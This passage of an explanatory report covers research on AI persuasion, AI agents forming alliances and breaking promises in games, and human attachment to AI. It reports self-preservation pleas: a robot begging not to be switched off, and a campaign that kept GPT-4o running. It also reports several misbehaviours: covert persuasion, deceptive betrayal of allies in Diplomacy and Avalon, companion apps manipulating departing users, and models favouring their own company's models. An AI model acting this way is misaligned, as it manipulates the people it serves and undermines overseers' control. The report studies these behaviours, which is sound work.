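Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The video's minimum-wage figure is less reliable than the others because a technical fault left the participants assigned to it with a blank screen. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of people.

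A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot argued for. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently performed best in the contests with human experts, which ran until May 2026.

The chatbots may have outperformed the video partly because people spent more time on the subject with them. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. But earlier experiments by the same group found no significant difference between an older model and campaign advertisements, so newer models do seem to have become more persuasive.

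### Is it just the number of facts?

The contest with the debaters suggests that AI is persuasive because it gives people more facts than a human can. In the earlier 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompts that led the AI to make more checkable claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders.

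These are correlations, and the test that slowed the AI down changed several things at once. It cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, but it also made the AI's messages shorter and its replies slower. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell about half as much.

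*Just the Facts* (2026) tested how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on facts, using conversations in which the AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When the AI could present facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points. When it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Lin and colleagues likewise found that their chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

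In the same conspiracy experiment, when the researchers asked the AI to be as brief as possible, it wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. This seems to count against sheer quantity, but it fits the debating result if each extra fact adds less than the one before. In the debates, the AI lost 4.2 points when its claims were cut from 37 to 12. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, cutting them by a third should lower the score by only about 1.5 points. The conspiracy experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size, because its comparisons were uncertain by about 4 points either way.

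In the benchmark, telling GPT-4.1 to use information in its arguments made it less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 more supporters per 100 people to 12.7. The same instruction made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and gave no overall gain across all four models. Newer models may already fill their answers with facts without being told to, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. Facts seem to be necessary for most of the effect, but asking for more of them doesn't always help.

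### More facts, more of them false

Some of the factual claims that AI models use to persuade people are inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.

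With every method combined, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 and 1, and would have no easy way to tell which were accurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it didn't become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones.

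Falsehoods don't put people off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt it had lied or made things up. A persuader that cares only about winning therefore has little reason to check its facts.

The errors can also favour one side. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In Vanguard, Rand attributes this to the models copying patterns in their training data, where he says right-leaning content tends to be less accurate. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened even though the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful.

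### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters to a campaign only if it leads to a vote, a signature or a payment. In the last of the contests with human experts, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

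Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 petition experiments suggest that changing minds and prompting action depend on different things. The versions of the AI that participants said taught them the most also changed their attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.87), but did not collect more signatures. The prompt that most increased signing let the model combine every available technique, such as asking people to plan when they would act or starting with a small request. It raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue.

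The researchers conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour, but their evidence is only suggestive. The near-zero correlation between the effects on support and on signing came from only 15 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation in signing that could correlate with the effects on support.

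Facts can move people to act. In the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what a gift to the charity would achieve, and it easily beat the canvassers. Facts about what an action will accomplish may work differently from facts about why the cause is right.

The result was weaker for a task that took more effort than signing or donating. Participants could raise money by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI made 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty, one of eight, was excluded.

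### Eight weeks outside the survey

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. An eight-week field experiment from November 2026, with 3,160 participants, came closer to everyday life. It tested stealth persuasion, in which the AI promotes a view without saying so. Stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single overt conversation.

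If the standard deviation were 30 points on a 100-point scale, those shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points. The overt conversation therefore worked about as well as those in the paid surveys, so AI persuasion still worked. The stealthy version lacked several things that a survey provides.

An AI that persuades people openly in a survey has advantages over one that does so covertly while helping with another task. Survey participants have set aside ten minutes for the subject, while someone who wants help with a letter will skim past a remark about parking policy. People who have agreed to discuss a policy also expect to hear arguments for it. An openly persuasive AI can list 37 facts in a row, but a covert one would reveal its aim by doing so. Being open also seems to make the AI little or no less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade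 them did not detectably weaken its effect.

The subject also has to come up before an assistant can persuade anyone about it. Suppose Councillor Reyes asks an assistant 200 questions over eight weeks, and three concern parking. An assistant with a hidden preference for the meters would have three brief opportunities to persuade Reyes, and any effect it had in the second week might have partly faded by the eighth.

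Both designs have limits. A paid survey measures the AI's effect on people who are listening, but not how many people would listen if nobody paid them. A field experiment includes people who never raised the subject or didn't notice the hint, so a small average effect could mean that stealth persuasion fails when the AI tries it, or that the AI rarely had the chance to try. Looking only at people who did raise the subject wouldn't settle this, because they probably care more about it than others do. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant.

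Even when the average effect is small, the effect on particular people can be larger. If Councillor Reyes used the assistant to summarise her papers before every meeting, she would read what it wrote about the meters attentively each time they were on the agenda.

### Why is so little AI persuasion visible?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the real-world impacts of AI persuasion remain uncertain. Its researchers led several of the largest experiments on it.

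Sceptics such as Simon argue that getting people's attention has always been much harder than persuading them once they are listening. The experience of campaigns supports this. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one firm reports that over 3 million text messages led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved someone by 10 points, the average effect across all recipients would be about 0.1 points, and most of that would fade within months.

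Getting voters' attention also costs money. Chen and colleagues included the cost of reaching voters as well as persuading them. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but modest saving.

Most conversations with chatbots also involve no attempt to persuade. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts about the election. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers leaned slightly towards that user's party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. That might reinforce people's views but is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

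People who worry about AI persuasion can reply that nobody would notice an effect of one or two points, because an actual election has no comparison group. If AI conversations had moved a million voters by a point each, the result would look like an ordinary shift in opinion. The lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The cost estimate may also be out of date, because it is based on an older model that was no more persuasive than an advertisement. On immigration, the models in the 2026 benchmark had about 1.5 times the effect of the human video. If the cost of reaching people stayed the same, this would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $32 and $50.

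The strongest reply is that chatbots already have people's attention. According to CITP Blog, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't need to send 86 messages to start a conversation. These assistants mostly avoid taking sides now, but their operators could change that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that developers could sway public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argues that society will have to choose what to do with this technology, and that doing nothing would count as a choice.

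The sceptics seem right about strangers who contact voters in bulk, because few voters respond and the effects fade, which leaves little of the 10 points. Their case is weaker for assistants that people choose to consult. The field experiment suggests that stealth persuasion has small effects over eight weeks, but it can't rule out larger effects from years of use or from open advocacy.

The attention argument is weakest when the target is a single official. Councillor Reyes has to read about the parking contract because it's her job to decide on it. But she knows more about it than most survey participants know about their assigned issue, hears from the other side, and will have to defend her vote in public. None of these experiments was designed to test people in her position.

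## Can AI agents form alliances and win votes?

AI agents can form alliances and win votes in games, although most of their opponents are other AI agents. Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play against people. It beat them mainly by planning better moves, and it persuaded them less often than they persuaded each other. Games are useful for studying alliances because they record who promised what to whom and what each player then did.

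### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each run a European power in 1901 and compete to control most of the map. Players talk privately in pairs, write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously. They need each other's support to gain ground, but the rules don't require them to keep promises.

Meta AI (2022) describes Cicero as a language model coupled to a planning engine. Meta trained the language model on more than 40,000 games from webDiplomacy.net and labelled the messages in those games with the moves they concerned, so that a planned move could steer what the model wrote. If Cicero was playing France and its plan needed English support for a move into Burgundy, the model would write a message to England requesting that support.

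On each turn, Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. Its planning algorithm then adjusted the predictions to find moves with better expected results that were still close to how people play. After the algorithm chose moves for Cicero and a partner, the language model wrote several candidate messages. Filters removed those that were nonsensical, unhelpful or inconsistent with the plan.

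The planning also made Cicero harder to trick. Suppose an opponent falsely writes that Cicero agreed to leave Paris. A system that only imitated human players might leave, because in past games such messages usually followed a real agreement.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. According to Meta AI, it scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Gizmodo reported that it also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

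### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reported that Cicero never "intentionally" lies. The design supports a narrow version of this claim. Meta built Cicero to send messages that matched its plan at the time, but it could change the plan later without telling anyone, so an ally could rely on a promise that Cicero had already dropped.

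*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts such a silent change of plan as deception because it alters what the ally believes and does. The change would not count if deception meant deliberately causing a false belief, but the ally loses the same territory under either definition.

They also measured how Cicero behaved in 24 games with 69 human players who knew an AI was taking part. Before each round of talks, the players entered the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

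| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken commitments less often. The second comparison is rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were real. People were also poor judges of honesty. They admitted telling each other 45 lies, and the recipients spotted five.

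Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, but apparently not because of its conversation. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, copies that exchanged meaningful messages gained at most about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies that exchanged random messages from old games. By comparison, copies playing as France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing as Russia.

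### What have later models done in Diplomacy?

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a text description of the board and had it play France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score.

Over eight games each, the four models tested broke an average of 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51% (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) of their promises. These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of someone's way, but 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. Some of this was probably incompetence, since the models often got the orders for supporting another unit wrong.

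Someone who reads the private messages may be able to tell which alliances will hold. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, used language models to extract agreements from players' messages, then estimated what each player stood to gain from an agreement and how likely the partner was to honour it. The resulting scores separated agreements that players kept from those they broke.

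Duffy and colleagues also tested how an isolated player could win others over. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations in one round of talks. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. Every recipient was the same small model, Mistral-Small, so these results may reflect its weaknesses more than how diplomacy works.

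Negotiation doesn't always help an AI agent. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 ended with much less territory when the game allowed negotiation. In the games run by Duffy and colleagues, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 kept such good relations with its neighbours that it held back from taking their territory.

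### Winning the votes of the players you beat

An agent that breaks promises in Diplomacy can still win if it captures enough territory. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which betrayal is riskier because the losers choose the winner. Seven AI models play the game under anonymous names.

The first five rounds follow the same pattern:

1. Each player picks another for a private conversation.
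2. Each player makes a pitch to the whole group for staying in the game.
3. The players vote in secret, and the one with the most votes leaves. The game settles ties at random.
4. All the players, including those who have left, update their memory of the game.

In the final round, the two remaining players make their pitches and the five eliminated players vote for a winner. The voters may include allies that a finalist turned on to survive.

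In one game, with five players left, one player pointed out that two others were using nearly identical language and must be coordinating. The accuser was right, since one of the two had said openly that they had agreed on a common standard for voting. The two and a third player then voted the accuser out for raising the matter. Three was the smallest number of votes that guaranteed a win. The same three removed the remaining outsider, and then two of them voted out the third, so the jury had to choose between two players who had both betrayed an ally.

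Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated a skill, λ, for each. The chance that model i wins is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λᵢ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest skill, at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. Against six opponents of skill 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 ÷ (5.64 + 6), or about 48% of games, compared with 14% if all seven players were equally skilled. If GPT-5.2 replaced one of those opponents, GPT-5.5's chance of winning would fall to 5.64 ÷ (5.64 + 3.10 + 5), or 41%.

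GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 actual games (45%), which were against mixed opponents. Its skill score could plausibly be anywhere from 3.73 to 7.97, which would mean winning between 38% and 57% of games against opponents of skill 1. The score covers everything that contributes to a win, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.5 argued better or chose its allies better.

### Do models favour their own company's models?

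The formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy's own data cast doubt on this. When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points (plausible range 4.7 to 11.8) more likely to vote for that finalist than other jurors were.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models (percentage points) |
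|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 |
| Google | 10.4 |
| xAI | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly different from zero, so the order of the others means little.

A preference of this size can matter in a close vote. If two finalists are evenly matched, each of the five jurors has a 50% chance of backing either one. If all five jurors come from one finalist's company and each is 8.3 points more likely to support it, that finalist wins about 65% of the time. With OpenAI's 15.7 points, it wins about 78%. These figures assume that the jurors decide independently, but models from one company may make the same mistakes, which would make their votes correlated, as a shared adviser would.

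Outside games, a business might use several AI agents to choose between proposals written by other AI agents. If most of the judging agents came from one developer, proposals written by that developer's models could have an unplanned advantage. Murphy's result doesn't show that this happens, but it is a good reason to test for it.

The players didn't know which company had made which model, so they can't have been following a label. They may have preferred reasoning or writing that resembled their own, but the study doesn't establish the cause. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents do see labels. It put 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of freely downloadable models, into games where the whole group had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove, and where the rules didn't reward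 favouritism.

When agents could see every agent's family, the groups split into factions by family. This happened in all 24 setups with family labels and in none of the 12 without. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, and factions also formed around arbitrary colours. Labelled groups succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups.

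The unlabelled groups had no factions, but this may not conflict with Murphy's result. The researchers were looking for whole factions, so they could have missed a mild preference like the one in Agent Island, and they tested different models. If OpenAI's or Google's models respond to labels in the same way, the preference would probably be larger where agents can see which company made the others.

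### Reputation over many games

Lawmakers and lobbyists deal with the same people for years, so a broken promise can hurt them later. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tested whether AI agents build reputations in The Resistance: Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. Any evil player on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions, but still loses if the evil side can identify Merlin, a good player who knows which players are evil.

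The agents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games with randomly assigned roles and kept notes on each other from one game to the next. By game 20, two of them had collected the most compliments in these notes, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". Over the next 30 games, those two won 46% more places on mission teams than the two with the fewest compliments.

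This is a correlation between two pairs of players, and luck may explain part of it. The agents learned everyone's role after each game, and they called a player "straightforward" almost only when that player had been good. An agent that drew good roles early could therefore have earned a better reputation without behaving any differently. Some agents noticed this problem, including one that warned in game 35 that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was now evil.

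Agents can also build trust in order to betray it. When the model was set to reason for longer, evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games (75%), compared with 36% of 76 games at the lowest reasoning setting. Twelve games are too few for a precise estimate, but the higher rate is worrying for anyone who judges an AI agent by its record on small matters.

High scores in such games aren't always evidence of social skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analysed a contest between 944 agents from 76 teams at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In Secret Mafia, another game of hidden roles, a few agents made so many invalid moves that the rankings partly reflected which agents could survive their opponents' errors.

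### Do AI coalitions hold together?

An alliance is of little use if its members keep leaving. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents running on models from 2024 divide themselves into teams to answer questions. They called a division stable if no agent preferred to join another team or work alone.

With a plain prompt, the agents reached a stable division in 41.8% of attempts. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A structured prompt that had them compare each team's abilities, its likely performance and the effort of coordinating raised it to 73.2%. The main reason seems to be that agents with the structured prompt were more consistent, giving the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% for those with the plain prompt.

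But a stable team isn't necessarily a good one. The study scores a team by adding up its members' abilities and subtracting a penalty that grows with team size, then divides the result among the members. In its worked example, each member gets 0.10 in a two-agent team and 0.02 in a three-agent team. By the same formula, any of the three agents would get at least 0.30 by working alone. So the agents that formed stable teams were consistent, but may not have been acting in their own interests. Stable teams can also harm others, as when a group of AI sellers keeps prices high.

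These teams were working on a task rather than trying to win a vote, so it isn't clear that the same prompt would keep a voting bloc together, especially if a rival could offer its members something better.

### Drafting a text that a majority will accept

The skill of finding terms that a majority will accept can also help people agree. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 participants, each with a preferred sentence about how to deal with global warming. Software turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists.

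An AI mediator then repeatedly picked two groups and asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined their positions. It proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, giving more weight to the larger group. In the simplest version, participants accepted a proposal if it was closer to their preferred sentence than the status quo was. The process ended when a majority supported one sentence.

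The best version of the mediator needed about 5 rounds on average. Asking for one combined sentence instead of ten took 7.5 rounds, and proposing random sentences took about 42. But the participants were simulated. Real people may reject a sentence close to their own view because of a single word or because of who else supports it.

Whoever drafts the compromise also has a lot of power. Suppose a town has no parking meters, and three councillors would ideally have 100, 160 and 200. Each will accept any number that is closer to her ideal than zero is. A neutral mediator might propose 180, and all three would accept. But the councillor who wants 160 would accept anything below 320, and the one who wants 200 would accept anything below 400. If the meter company's AI agent drafts the proposal, it could therefore propose 319 and win by two votes to one, even though no councillor wants more than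 200. The councillors can prevent this if they can amend the proposal or if someone else can put forward a rival draft.

### Would any of this work on people?

Cicero was the only system in these games and simulations that dealt with people, and its language model was tiny by today's standards. Newer models have out-persuaded expert debaters in text conversations, so they would probably do better than Cicero's 10.9%. But a survey participant loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy. Diplomacy players lose territory when they take bad advice, and Councillor Reyes, who has to answer to voters, is in a similar position.

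People also admitted to telling Cicero 273 lies but each other only 45, although they sent Cicero only about twice as many messages. An AI agent that openly seeks human allies may face the same suspicion. One that hides that it is an AI risks being found out, since Cicero's opponents could usually tell which players were AI by the end of a game.

The results of games between AI agents are harder to apply to people. Mistral-Small often obeyed a fake administrator's command, which a councillor is unlikely to do. The stakes are also low. Murphy gave the models no reward for winning and warns that they might behave differently if more depended on the result. Players also have to vote on schedule, while a council can postpone a decision, check a claim or put a promise into a contract.

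The results apply more directly where AI agents deal with each other, which already happens outside games. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, taking on roles that nobody had designed. Councillors may also start using AI assistants to compare bids and negotiate terms. The meter company's agent could then try to win over the assistants, which may be easier to persuade than the councillors.

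## Can affection or pity for an AI change what people and companies do?

Affection and pity can change decisions about an AI system's own future, at least when people lose little by giving in. In a laboratory experiment, some people left a robot switched on because it begged them to, though most switched it off anyway. In August 2025, OpenAI brought back a model days after removing it, partly because users missed it, but retired it six months later. There is much less evidence that liking an AI changes people's minds about anything else.

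### Why would anyone feel sorry for a machine?

People may feel affection or pity for an AI because they attribute a mind to it. According to media equation theory, people automatically follow the social rules they would use with a person whenever a machine gives them a few social cues, such as talking and responding, even if they know the machine feels nothing (described in Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*).

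Self-disclosure, or sharing personal information, also builds closeness. Councillor Reyes might tell her assistant about a row with a colleague, and the assistant might reply with an invented story of its own. She may also feel reciprocity, the sense of owing something to whoever has helped you, after the assistant has answered her letters for months. If she came to depend on the assistant, she could also feel fear of loss on hearing that the council might cancel it.

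Users can become emotionally attached to an AI system without believing it has a mind. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber points out that people also form strong feelings for cars and houses (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Researchers have tested some of these routes with AI. In experiments, a friendly manner made people more likely to think an AI was conscious, slightly more willing to confide in it and sadder when conversations ended. The evidence that people reciprocate is weaker. People are often polite to chatbots that plead with them, but the main experiments didn't test whether people do more for an AI that has done them a favour.

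### A robot that begged to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues asked 85 people, nearly all of them students, to spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week's activities with the robot and then played a question-and-answer game with it. Participants believed they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

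In the experiment, the robot joked and talked about its own tastes and experiences with some participants, and stuck to the task with others. At the end, the experimenter told every participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot then cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

| | Left the robot on | Tried to switch it off |
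|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 (30%) | 30 (70%) |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 (2%) | 41 (98%) |

Among people who switched the robot off, those who had heard its plea took an average of 10 seconds to press the button, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. But the robot's friendliness had no detectable effect on whether people left it on. The plea worked even when people had not bonded with the robot, and they hesitated longest when a businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because they didn't expect it.

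Pity was only one of the reasons participants gave. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice.

The participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody pressed them to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which an experimenter gave instructions. In one, every participant gave a robot what they believed was the maximum electric shock, although many felt uncomfortable. In the other, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer. That robot was much simpler than Nao, but the results suggest that people often act against their pity for a machine when someone in authority wants them to.

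### What happens when users try to leave a companion app?

Some companion apps now make similar appeals when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

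The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye message and the AI's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
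|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The direct appeal to pity was the least effective, and it made people much more eager to leave the app for good. The hint worked best, because people were curious about what the chatbot was going to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment explained why anyone stayed.

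Among sampled participants who kept writing after the plea of need, 54% replied politely. One participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Politeness kept people in the conversation for a few more seconds but did not change their minds about leaving. Across all five tactics, 75% of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

These were single conversations with a stranger, and the researchers note that guilt usually needs an established relationship, so it may matter more for long-term users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a user whose chatbot character acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. The user knew the character was artificial but still felt responsible for it, and spending time with other people began to feel like a betrayal. This is one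 person's account, so it doesn't show how common the feeling is.

### Four weeks with a model that wants to be friends

Researchers need to follow people for longer to see how attachment develops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model, and controlled how strongly it sought a relationship with the user by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that strengthens or weakens one trait, to its internal calculations. The model's behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had experiences of its own.

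The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five strengths. On 100-point scales, those with a relationship-seeking version reported these differences from those with a relationship-avoiding one:

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI in general seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Felt that the AI understood them | 10.3 |
| Sad when conversations ended | 6.0 |
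| Would seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| AI in general really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Comfortable sharing personal information | 2.5 |

People became attached even as the novelty wore off. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mainly because it jumped in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern of wanting more and liking less.

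Attachment peaked when the AI was moderately warm, and the most effusive version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak level of warmth. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to attachment. The topic of conversation mattered more, as people assigned to discuss personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics.

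After twenty conversations with the AI, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or twenty. Overall, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions of the AI than to relationship-avoiding ones.

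The trial shows that developers can make people attached to a model by adjusting its manner. But the AI never asked for a bigger favour than a goodbye, so the trial doesn't show that a person who is 6 points sadder about losing an AI would vote, pay or campaign to keep it.

### How users won GPT-4o back and lost it again

The clearest real case involves GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in 2024 that many users found unusually warm. In early August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

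Within days, Altman announced that people who paid for ChatGPT Plus could have GPT-4o back. He wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much users cared about some of the model's qualities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. He did not promise to keep it permanently and said OpenAI would watch how many people used it.

Later protests were less successful. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional conversations to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure and kept doing it, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article about the campaign on the Chinese technology site IT Home.

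On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated was about 100,000 people. Supporters sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, and some built their own versions using the access OpenAI still sold to software developers. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) reports that a petition had almost 21,000 signatures when OpenAI switched the model off as planned.

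Later that month, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters. By October 2026, the petition had 23,930 signatures, but the campaign's demands had shrunk. Some supporters now asked only that OpenAI preserve the model's weights, the numbers set during training. IT Home reports no response from the company.

### Was it affection that changed OpenAI's mind?

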